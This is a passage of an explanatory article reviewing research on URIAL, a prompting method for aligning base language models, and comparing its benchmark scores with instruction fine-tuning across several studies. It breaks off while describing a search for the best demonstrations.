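# Prompting versus instruction fine-tuning: how the URIAL method fared in the tests of Zhao et al. (2024)

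## The claim that three examples in a prompt can replace fine-tuning

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text, and fine-tuning on example answers and human judgements then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. In December 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington proposed a much cheaper alternative to the second stage. They left the model unchanged and put a page of rules and example answers in front of every question. Their paper, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, reported that three examples were enough to bring pre-trained models roughly level with their fine-tuned versions.

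Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL's three-example prompt works, but that a model using it usually performs worse than its fine-tuned version, especially in the second turn of a conversation. When prompting and fine-tuning used the same small set of good examples, they scored about equally on the first answer, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second.

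### Base models and what developers do to them

A base model is a language model that has only gone through pre-training. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will answer a question. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, relays an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, as if the user had started a list of exercises. Lin and colleagues describe base models repeating the question, making up extra questions, adding background to the question, or answering it in a way people don't find useful.

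The standard remedy begins with instruction fine-tuning (IFT). Developers collect pairs of instructions and good answers, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. Preference training often follows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several outputs for the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to earn a high score from the reward model. These stages together are called post-training, and the resulting model is called an instruct model.

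In-context learning (ICL) does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. If each example is a question followed by a helpful answer, the model is likely to answer the next question helpfully too. In-context alignment is the use of ICL to make a base model act as an assistant.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A prompt should achieve much of what fine-tuning does if the base model already has the abilities it needs. In 2022 OpenAI suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the idea explicit in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training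 "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The base model can already write in the style of an expert, a troll or an exam paper, on this view, and post-training trains it to use a particular one. They inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to teach it.

To test the corollary, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples, without preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the rest, in the uniform tone of an AI assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI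 model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model the team had fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

This is impressive for 1,000 examples, though GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues called LIMA less robust than a commercial product. LIMA was also weak at conversation, failing to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten live conversations. Its 1,000 training examples each paired one question with one answer. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues read this as more support for the hypothesis, since so few examples could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch. It also means that the few examples a model is given need to include the kind of behaviour one wants from it.

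### Comparing the two models token by token

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because it shows that a little training suffices but not what that training changed. Lin and colleagues used a simple method to look at the change itself.

Take a question *q* and let the instruct model write its whole answer, choosing its most probable token each time (greedy decoding). Call the tokens of the answer *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. Now go back through the answer. At each position *t*, give the base model the question and the answer so far, *o*₁ to *o*ₜ₋₁, and have it rank all possible next tokens by probability. The rank it assigns to *o*ₜ, the token that the instruct model actually chose, is η. Lin and colleagues sort the positions by this number:

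- unshifted, η = 1: both models have the same first choice;
- marginal, η = 2 or 3: the instruct model's choice is among the base model's top three;
- shifted, η > 3: the base model would be unlikely to produce the token.

In a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its instruct model on over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, leaving 7.8% shifted. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models had similarly low shares of shifted tokens. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", the words that open a list, and the vocabulary of apology and refusal. Content was mostly unshifted. For example, in the answer to a question about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice at that point in the text. The shifts were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer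 went on.

Some of the disagreements are too trivial to count as differences in ability. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the instruct model continued "two American comic book" with "artists", which had a probability of 48%, against 45% for "writers". The base model ranked "writers" first and "artists" third.

However, the method has a serious limit, because the base model never has to write its own answer. At every position it receives the instruct model's preceding words, so any mistake it would have made earlier has already been corrected. By the time it ranks "Chihuahua", the instruct model has written the answer up to the point where a breed name must come next. On its own, the base model would soon produce different text. As a rough calculation, if each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the two models would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the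 time. The real figure for the first ten tokens is probably lower, because the shifts cluster at the start. The base model also gets a little help from Lin and colleagues' template, which puts the query and the answer under separate headings.

So the 92.2% is good evidence that the base model can access the relevant knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it could produce the answer, because a small share of tokens can determine the direction of the rest. A later paper, *Nudging* (2024), repeats the analysis on larger models, finds that disagreement rises where the base model is uncertain, and proposes inserting the instruct model's tokens at those points to steer the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a more direct test for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, which swaps tokens between such a model and its base model only where their predictions diverge beyond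 a threshold. Later papers differ on the hypothesis as a whole. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) cites as support that examples and hints can recover an instruct model's answers from a base model, while *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

### What is in the URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues reasoned from the token analysis that if a base model continues well after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", a prompt might set the style of the answer and the model could supply the content. Their prompt, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words, long. It stays the same for every question, so a computer can process it once and store the result.

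The URIAL prompt opens with a short set of rules adapted from the instructions that accompany Llama-2's instruct model. The rules describe the text that follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and explain its headings. Under these rules, the assistant should give helpful, honest, well-structured and engaging answers, must not produce harmful or false content, and may decline controversial requests.

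Three demonstrations follow, each a question and an answer. One user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Another asks the assistant to play a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The third asks for some common types of renewable energy.

"Restyled" refers to the answers. A plain answer to the energy question would be a bare list: solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal, biomass. URIAL's answer begins "Hello! Absolutely, below are some of the most common types", gives five numbered items, each with a heading and an explanation, and ends with a summary and an invitation to ask more. The detective answer has the same structure, plus a closing reminder about the law. The torture answer has no list, but it also opens with a greeting, followed by a somewhat sympathetic refusal, a suggestion of what to do instead and a closing "Remember".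 These are nearly the same tokens that were shifted in the earlier analysis, and the base model can now copy them from the prompt.

### The original results

To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues assembled Just-Eval, a benchmark of 1,000 instructions drawn from existing collections of test questions. GPT-4 grades the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 are meant to provoke harmful answers, and ChatGPT grades the answers to those for safety on the same scale. The table gives the average over all six qualities.

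| Base model | Question in a template, no examples | URIAL | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With Mistral-7B-v0.1, URIAL beat the instruct model on all six qualities. With Llama-2-70B, it led on every quality except safety, where it scored 4.96 against 5.00, and its average nearly matched ChatGPT's (4.75). The instruct model stayed ahead only with Llama-2-7B, the weakest base model. Lin and colleagues concluded that when pre-training is good enough, IFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed, "at least in the scenarios covered by our evaluation". They still expected tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

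The restyling seems to have been important. Three demonstrations with plain answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18. Three picked by a search of 800,000 for their similarity to each question raised it to 3.72, still well below the 4.33 that URIAL reached with the same three demonstrations for every question. But part of URIAL's gain is in qualities that its prompt demonstrates almost directly. By the published scores, safety and engagement account for about half of its improvement over the bare template on Llama-2-7B, and the prompt contains an example refusal and three friendly greetings.

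URIAL's wins over the Mistral and Llama-2-70B instruct models look closer to parity than to a clear advantage. The lead on Llama-2-70B is 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and most of the strong systems score within a few tenths of the maximum. Answer length does not obviously explain the wins, since URIAL's answers were longer than the instruct model's for Mistral but much shorter for Llama-2-70B. Human annotators compared answers to 100 of the instructions and mostly saw no difference. For Mistral, they preferred URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the instruct model in 8.9%, with 71.1% ties; for Llama-2-70B, 75.1% were ties. The Mistral instruct model was also fairly easy to beat, because it had received IFT but no preference training.

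The larger problem is that, as Zhao and colleagues point out, only 8% of Just-Eval comes from MT-Bench, at the time one of the most popular tests of instruction following. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4 grades both answers in each conversation from 1 to 10, and the overall score is the mean of the 160 grades. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, especially of mathematics, but excluding ties it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. MT-Bench also separates strong models more widely. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99, whereas their Just-Eval scores were within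 0.05 of each other.

The second turn is harder because the model has to use what came before. For example, one conversation asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The 8% of Just-Eval taken from MT-Bench amounts to 80 instructions, one per conversation, so it can hardly have tested this. Lin and colleagues said that URIAL can handle longer conversations if the earlier exchanges are appended to the prompt, but they gave only one example, in which Llama-2-7B helps a user improve a Bloody Mary. The model does reasonably well, though when the user asks for a name for the improved drink, one of its suggestions is "The Bloody Mary". It also repeats "Hello!" in its second and fourth answers, because every demonstration in the prompt opens with a greeting.

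## Nine base models with URIAL against their fine-tuned versions

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on nine base models using all of MT-Bench, including the second turns. Five of the models are from Meta's Llama series and three are from Mistral. The ninth is GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before any post-training, which the team accessed through an OpenAI programme for researchers. They compared each base model with its developer's own instruct model, even where outsiders had fine-tuned the same base model to a higher score.

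The team took GPT-4's scores and most of the URIAL scores from the code repository of AI2 Mosaic, the Allen Institute for AI group that developed URIAL. For their own runs, they copied URIAL's decoding settings, using greedy decoding for every model and a penalty for repeated tokens in the base models. In the table, the gap is the instruct model's average minus URIAL's.

| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: instruct | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: instruct | Average: URIAL | Average: instruct | Gap |
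|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.70 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 | 2.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | – | 5.31 | – | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 0.18 |
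| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.37 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (compressed to 4 bits) | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 2.49 |

URIAL has the lower average in all nine pairs. It comes closest with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, where it leads on the first turn and trails on the second. These are the two base models with which URIAL beat the instruct versions in the original study, and the first-turn scores reproduce that result fairly well on a different benchmark. The scores across the nine pairs also suggest that the original choice of models happened to favor URIAL. The 0.09 gap for Llama-2-70B is too small to be meaningful, since the average for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 changed by as much, from 7.64 to 7.55, when Zhao and colleagues ran it three more times.

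Most of URIAL's deficit is in the second turn. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the mean gap is 0.78 points on the first answer and 1.99 on the second. AI2 Mosaic lists URIAL scores for eight other base models, including Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-2, and all eight score 1.0 to 2.4 points lower on the second turn than on the first. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is that the prompt contains no example of a follow-up question. LIMA's improvement after 30 training dialogues is consistent with this explanation, and adding two-turn demonstrations to URIAL raises the second-turn score.

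### Does the gap grow with the strength of the base model?

According to Zhao and colleagues, URIAL falls short "especially with more capable base LMs". Lin and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that URIAL catches up with fine-tuning once the base model is good enough. The two largest gaps in the table, for GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, support Zhao and colleagues' claim. But Llama-2-7B, the weakest base model of the nine, has a gap of 1.70, while the much stronger Llama-2-70B has almost none. Mixtral-8x22B, among the strongest, has a gap of 0.81. On the first turn alone, GPT-4's gap (1.00) is smaller than Llama-2-7B's (1.39).

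Within each Llama generation, the larger model has the smaller first-turn gap. The gap falls from 1.39 to −0.24 in Llama 2 and from 1.45 to 1.25 in Llama 3. Among models of about the same size, the gap is larger in the newer generation.

From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the average gap between the instruct model and the base model with URIAL widened by 2.25 points. The instruct model's score rose by 1.54 and URIAL's fell by 0.71. On the first turn, URIAL's score rose slightly, from 7.61 to 7.71, so the gap widened only because the instruct model improved by 1.59. On the second turn, the instruct model gained 1.48 and URIAL lost 1.52. The pattern is similar for the two versions of Mistral-7B, where the gap grew from 0.18 to 1.37. The instruct model's improvement accounts for two thirds of that growth.

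A better instruct model could come from a better base model, more post-training, or both. The nine pairs can't show which, because developers were improving both stages at the same time. The problem would be worse in a comparison of current models. In 2022 OpenAI's post-training was tiny compared with its pre-training, whereas *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) estimates that post-training now uses about as much data as all of GPT-3's pre-training. A cleaner test compares fine-tuning a base model on a fixed set of data with putting the same data in its prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did later for two base models.

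More post-training can't explain why URIAL's own score fell on Llama-3-70B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best demonstrations differ from one base model to another, and nobody chose URIAL's three with the newer models in mind. As evidence, they report that demonstrations that had helped Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave mixed results on Mixtral and on a long-context version of Llama-2-7B. A poor match may well be part of the reason, but it should also have hurt Llama-3-70B's first answers, and it didn't. There is good evidence that the gap is larger in newer models, but only weak evidence that capability is the reason.

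### What the prompted models get wrong

The scores for MT-Bench's eight categories, which average both turns, give some idea of where URIAL loses points. Instruct models lead in 62 of the 72 comparisons. URIAL leads in nine, all with Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 or Mixtral, and there is one tie. The next table shows the two pairs with the largest gaps, and Llama-2-7B for reference.

| Category | Llama-2-7B, URIAL | Llama-3-70B, URIAL | Llama-3-70B, instruct | GPT-4-Base, URIAL | GPT-4 |
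|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.65 | 4.35 | 7.85 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Mathematics | 1.60 | 3.80 | 7.35 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| Reasoning | 3.45 | 4.95 | 6.25 | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| Extraction | 3.40 | 6.20 | 9.75 | 8.20 | 9.38 |
| Humanities | 8.08 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 5.93 | 9.95 |
| Roleplay | 7.48 | 7.25 | 9.30 | 6.90 | 8.90 |
| Science | 6.80 | 8.55 | 9.60 | 6.45 | 9.70 |
| Writing | 6.20 | 8.10 | 9.80 | 6.10 | 9.65 |

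With Llama-3-70B, URIAL trails the instruct version most in coding, mathematics and extraction (pulling facts out of a text), by about 3.5 points in each. This suggests that URIAL doesn't lose points only for style, which should matter little in coding and mathematics. Nearly all of the change in these gaps since Llama 2 comes from the instruct models. In mathematics, Llama-2-70B scored 3.60 with URIAL and 4.10 after fine-tuning, while Llama-3-70B scored 0.20 higher with URIAL and 3.25 higher with its developer's post-training. Each category score averages only 20 grades, and GPT-4 is a poor judge of mathematics, but differences of this size are unlikely to be noise.

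GPT-4-Base has almost the reverse profile. It trails by only 0.82 in mathematics, and by 4.02 in the humanities and 3.55 in writing. With the same prompt, it scores lower than Llama-2-7B in four of the eight categories: humanities, roleplay, science and writing. It is hard to believe that GPT-4-Base knows less history than Llama-2-7B, or writes worse. More likely the prompt fails to bring out what the model can do, mainly in the second turn, where GPT-4-Base averages 5.04. (GPT-4 is also grading its own answers in this pair, which may flatter the instruct model a little.)

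Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and instruct models on mathematics at sizes from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 29.0% as a base model and 67.2% as an instruct model. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 52.6% and 59.8%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 93.8% and 94.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored higher as a base model (95.4%) than as an instruct model (91.5%).

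So a large base model can often get the right answer at least once in 20 attempts. MT-Bench allows only one attempt, and users normally want the first answer to be right, so post-training may help in mathematics partly by making models more reliable. The comparison somewhat favors the base models, though, because Munjal and colleagues started the base models' 20 attempts from different first tokens, a method known to draw out reasoning, but sampled the instruct models in the ordinary way.

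The split by subject also appears outside MT-Bench. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares official base models with the best scores that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. The base models come close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. They fall well below them on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer.

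### A retest on URIAL's own benchmark

Zhao and colleagues changed both the benchmark and most of the models, so either change could explain URIAL's worse results. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, returned to Just-Eval with newer models. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and EuroLLM, a multilingual European family, using the original English prompt. A later version of GPT-4 graded the answers. Their averages exclude safety, which they report separately.

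| Base model | Question in a template, no examples | URIAL | Instruct model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 0.32 |

In the original figures of Lin and colleagues, also excluding safety, Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored only 0.02 below its instruct model (4.34 against 4.36). The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.77 on the same benchmark, with a single turn. A change of test therefore can't fully explain the results on MT-Bench, and the newer models must matter too. URIAL's largest deficit with Llama 3.1 8B is in depth, where it scores 3.16 against 4.51.

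In both families the gap is wider for the smaller model, which fits Lin and colleagues' view that URIAL needs a good base model. The gap is also much wider for Llama than for EuroLLM. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest this may be because the Llama instruct models had preference training and the EuroLLM ones did not.

That conjecture can explain only part of the difference. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.75 points larger than EuroLLM 9B's, and 0.42 of those points come from the Llama base model's lower score with URIAL, which later training of the instruct model could not have caused. The Llama 3 base models may be harder to prompt. In a few sample answers, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) finds that these models often keep returning to generic definitions or repeat the question, while the Qwen3 base models produce orderly lists.

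The first version of Ponce and Etchegoyhen's paper also includes a nearly direct test. They trained the EuroLLM 1.7B instruct model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on about 64,000 pairs raised its score from 3.28 to 3.46, widening its lead over URIAL from 0.32 to 0.50. The change is in the predicted direction but leaves most of the difference from Llama 3.2 1B's gap of 1.50 unexplained, though one round of DPO on public data is much less than Meta's post-training. On safety, EuroLLM 1.7B scored higher with URIAL (3.23) than after its developers' fine-tuning (1.63).

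#### Other languages

Ponce and Etchegoyhen machine-translated the benchmark and the URIAL prompt into Spanish and French, and native speakers corrected the translations. They conclude that prompting lags further behind fine-tuning outside English. The gap does grow for EuroLLM 9B, from 0.02 in English to 0.37 in Spanish and 0.31 in French, but it shrinks slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.77 to 0.68 and 0.70.

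The conclusion thus depends on EuroLLM 9B, whose English score with URIAL is in doubt. An appendix gives it as 4.09 instead of 4.27, which would make the English gap 0.20. Apart from safety, every score in that row matches the Spanish one, so the 4.09 is probably a copying mistake, but the discrepancy makes the rise less certain. For Basque, which has far less training text, the revised version of the paper reports 3.99 for URIAL and 4.57 for the instruct model with Latxa 3.1 8B, a Llama model adapted to the language. This gap is also smaller than Llama's in English.

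A clearer warning is that, with Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL's safety score fell from 4.79 in English to 3.69 in Spanish, while the instruct model's stayed at 4.93. In French, URIAL scored 4.88, slightly above the instruct model, so translation itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

#### Answers that fail completely

Averages can hide rare useless answers, so Ponce and Etchegoyhen also counted how often models produced endless output or unrequested computer code. URIAL almost eliminated the unrequested code. Without examples, the two small base models produced it in 19.0% and 23.5% of their English answers. With URIAL, those rates fell to 0.2% and 0.1%.

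Endless output is harder to prevent. In the revised counts, 13.4% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers with URIAL never ended, compared with none from the instruct model and 4.75% from the base model without examples. The first version of the paper, which searched for strings repeated more than five times, had found only 1.3%. Even if every endless answer received the lowest grade and would otherwise have matched the instruct model's average, this would explain only about 0.4 of the 1.50-point gap. The larger models had the problem less often, and for EuroLLM 9B it was more common with the instruct model (3.8%) than with URIAL (1.3%).

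#### More recent base models

Nobody appears to have published a test of URIAL on a base model released in 2026. The closest test is *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which includes two slightly older base models and covers literary and linguistic analysis. On 222 questions, human graders gave DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7% of the available marks and its post-trained version 40.5%. Ministral 3 14B Base received 2.5%. However, the base models had different prompts and output limits from the post-trained ones, and their near-zero scores may reflect that set-up more than what the models could do with a good prompt.

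## What the prompt contributes and how far it can be improved

URIAL's scores depend on the decoding parameters as well as the prompt. These parameters set the rule for picking each next token. Zhao and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues did not explicitly discuss their choice of parameters, although a base model's answers can depend heavily on it.

### Decoding parameters

The model gives every possible next token a score, *z*. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the program favours tokens with high scores. The probability of picking token *i* is

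*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

At *T* = 1, the program samples from the model's unchanged probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering *T* to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At *T* = 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to *p* and samples only from those, so a value of 1 excludes no tokens. A repetition penalty above 1 lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which helps stop a base model from repeating itself.

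On MT-Bench, URIAL's code uses temperature 0, top-p 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. The benchmark's defaults have no repetition penalty and a temperature that varies with the topic. An example URIAL script from AI2 for another test uses temperature 0.3 and a penalty of 1.1.

Zhao and colleagues tried different temperatures and values of top-p on Mistral-7B-v0.2. With URIAL's settings, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no demonstrations, against 7.00 with URIAL. The instruct model scored about the same whatever the settings. Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reshapes the model's probabilities so that even loose sampling produces good text.

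Zhao et al. call the decoding scheme "the crucial ingredient" behind URIAL's success, which seems too strong. With the URIAL prompt, almost all the decoding settings gave similar scores, and only temperature 1 with top-p 1 did clearly worse. The model needed careful decoding when it had no demonstrations. Demonstrations and careful decoding look more like partial substitutes, perhaps because both make odd continuations less likely.

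The 6.61 is also a large revision from the first version of the paper, from May 2024. There, the same model scored only 2.93 without demonstrations, so the prompt seemed to be responsible for most of the final score. Zhao and colleagues added the decoding experiments in October 2024. The first and final versions list the same settings for this model, greedy decoding with a penalty of 1.15, so either the run behind the 2.93 departed from those settings or something else differed, such as the template around the question. The higher figure is more credible because, in other experiments in the final version, the same model scored 6.52 (GPT-4's grades vary slightly from run to run) and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25.

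However, the demonstrations matter much more on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 single-turn instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4-Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scores 2.9% without demonstrations and 8.1% with URIAL. Good decoding can make a base model's answers acceptable to a judge that grades them one at a time, but they still compare badly with a strong model's.

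Greedy decoding can also be improved on. It picks the most probable next token without considering what follows, so it can miss the most probable answer as a whole. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a method that repeatedly rewrites the answer from a random point onward and tends to keep versions with a higher overall probability under the base model. On competition mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that the model reached after reinforcement learning on such problems. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%. The method generates about nine times as many tokens, and the reinforcement learning it nearly matches covered only mathematics, far less than a developer's full post-training.

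### Which parts of the prompt matter

To separate the effects of the rules and the demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 with every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, including none, both with and without the rules. The rules made no significant difference to the score on either turn. Adding demonstrations raised the first-turn score but lowered the second-turn score. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) separately ablated the format, the system prompt and the examples, and also found the examples crucial.

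URIAL's harm to second-turn scores is small and may not be general. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scores 5.68 on the second turn with no prompt and 5.55 with URIAL, while Llama-3.1-8B rises slightly, from 5.17 to 5.31. The clearest damage is to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which doesn't need the prompt. With URIAL, its first-turn score falls from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48.

Zhao and colleagues tested what a base model takes from demonstrations by breaking the link between questions and answers in several ways and measuring the first-turn score. They did this with URIAL's three demonstrations and with a set of six that adds three found by the search described below.

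| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
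| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With URIAL's own three demonstrations, the questions add almost nothing. The answers alone score 6.94 and 6.83, compared with 6.99 and 6.95 for complete question-answer pairs. This is fairly good evidence that URIAL works by showing what an assistant's answer looks like. With six demonstrations, the questions matter more, adding 0.83 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that gain may arise because the researchers chose the three extra demonstrations that scored best as complete pairs.

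A wrong answer is usually worse than no demonstration. Llama-3.1-8B scores 7.81 when the six demonstrations in its prompt have correct answers and 2.13 when each answer is moved to the next question, on a scale that starts at 1. Classification seems to work differently. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models label text nearly as well when the labels in the demonstrations are random. A random label still comes from the right set of labels, so the prompt shows the model what kind of output to give. A chat prompt with mismatched answers shows an assistant that ignores the question, and a base model that predicts text well may continue that pattern.

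Zhao and colleagues conclude that answers from other categories, which have the wrong style, do the most harm. That holds in three of the four columns, but with six demonstrations Llama-3.1-8B does much worse with shifted answers (2.13) than with answers from other categories (4.36). The order of the bad conditions is therefore probably unreliable.

### More demonstrations

Thirty example answers might help more than three, and newer base models have context windows long enough to hold them. Lin and colleagues had suggested that extra demonstrations bring little. Zhao and colleagues tested this mainly with SkillMix, a dataset of about 4,000 synthetic examples by Kaur and colleagues. A language model first listed skills that instruction following requires. A program then drew two at random, and a strong model wrote a question and an answer that needed both. For "developing training programs"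 and "digital proficiency", the model wrote a request for help with a computer course for elderly people and a long, structured plan in reply.

Three random SkillMix examples did about as well as URIAL's handmade three, or better. Adding more raised the MT-Bench score up to somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations, after which it levelled off, even though Llama-3.1-8B had room for 250. The dataset also mattered, since extra demonstrations improved on URIAL only when they were of high quality. AlpacaEval 2.0, with ten times as many questions as MT-Bench, shows a similar plateau. These are the win rates, in percent, averaged over three runs:

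| Random SkillMix demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 11.98 | 8.66 |
| 3 | 12.50 | 11.56 |
| 10 | 14.86 | 15.11 |
| 20 | 13.20 | 15.18 |
| 30 | 12.45 | 13.90 |
| 50 | 13.80 | 15.49 |

Mistral-7B-v0.2 gets most of its improvement from the first demonstration, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gains slightly more from the next nine than from the first. Demonstrations after the tenth make no reliable difference for either model. By contrast, earlier studies found that many examples clearly help in summarisation, translation and classification. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that 12 demonstrations worked better than 3 in English, which is compatible with a plateau that starts at 10 or later.

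On Mistral-7B-v0.2, a single random SkillMix example also scores higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the whole URIAL prompt (11.98% versus 8.09%). This doesn't necessarily mean that the SkillMix answers are better, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the published SkillMix samples and also writes the competing answers in AlpacaEval 2.0 and judges the results. A base model that copies GPT-4-Turbo's style may gain an advantage that it wouldn't have with human readers.

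### Searching for the best demonstrations

Random examples vary in how much they help, so Zhao and colleagues also selected demonstrations by their effect on the score. Their greedy search works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random examples from SkillMix.
2. Add each one to URIAL as a fourth demonstration, which makes 100 different prompts.
3. Run MT-Bench with every prompt, with GPT-4-Turbo as a cheaper judge, and keep the example that gives the highest first-turn score.
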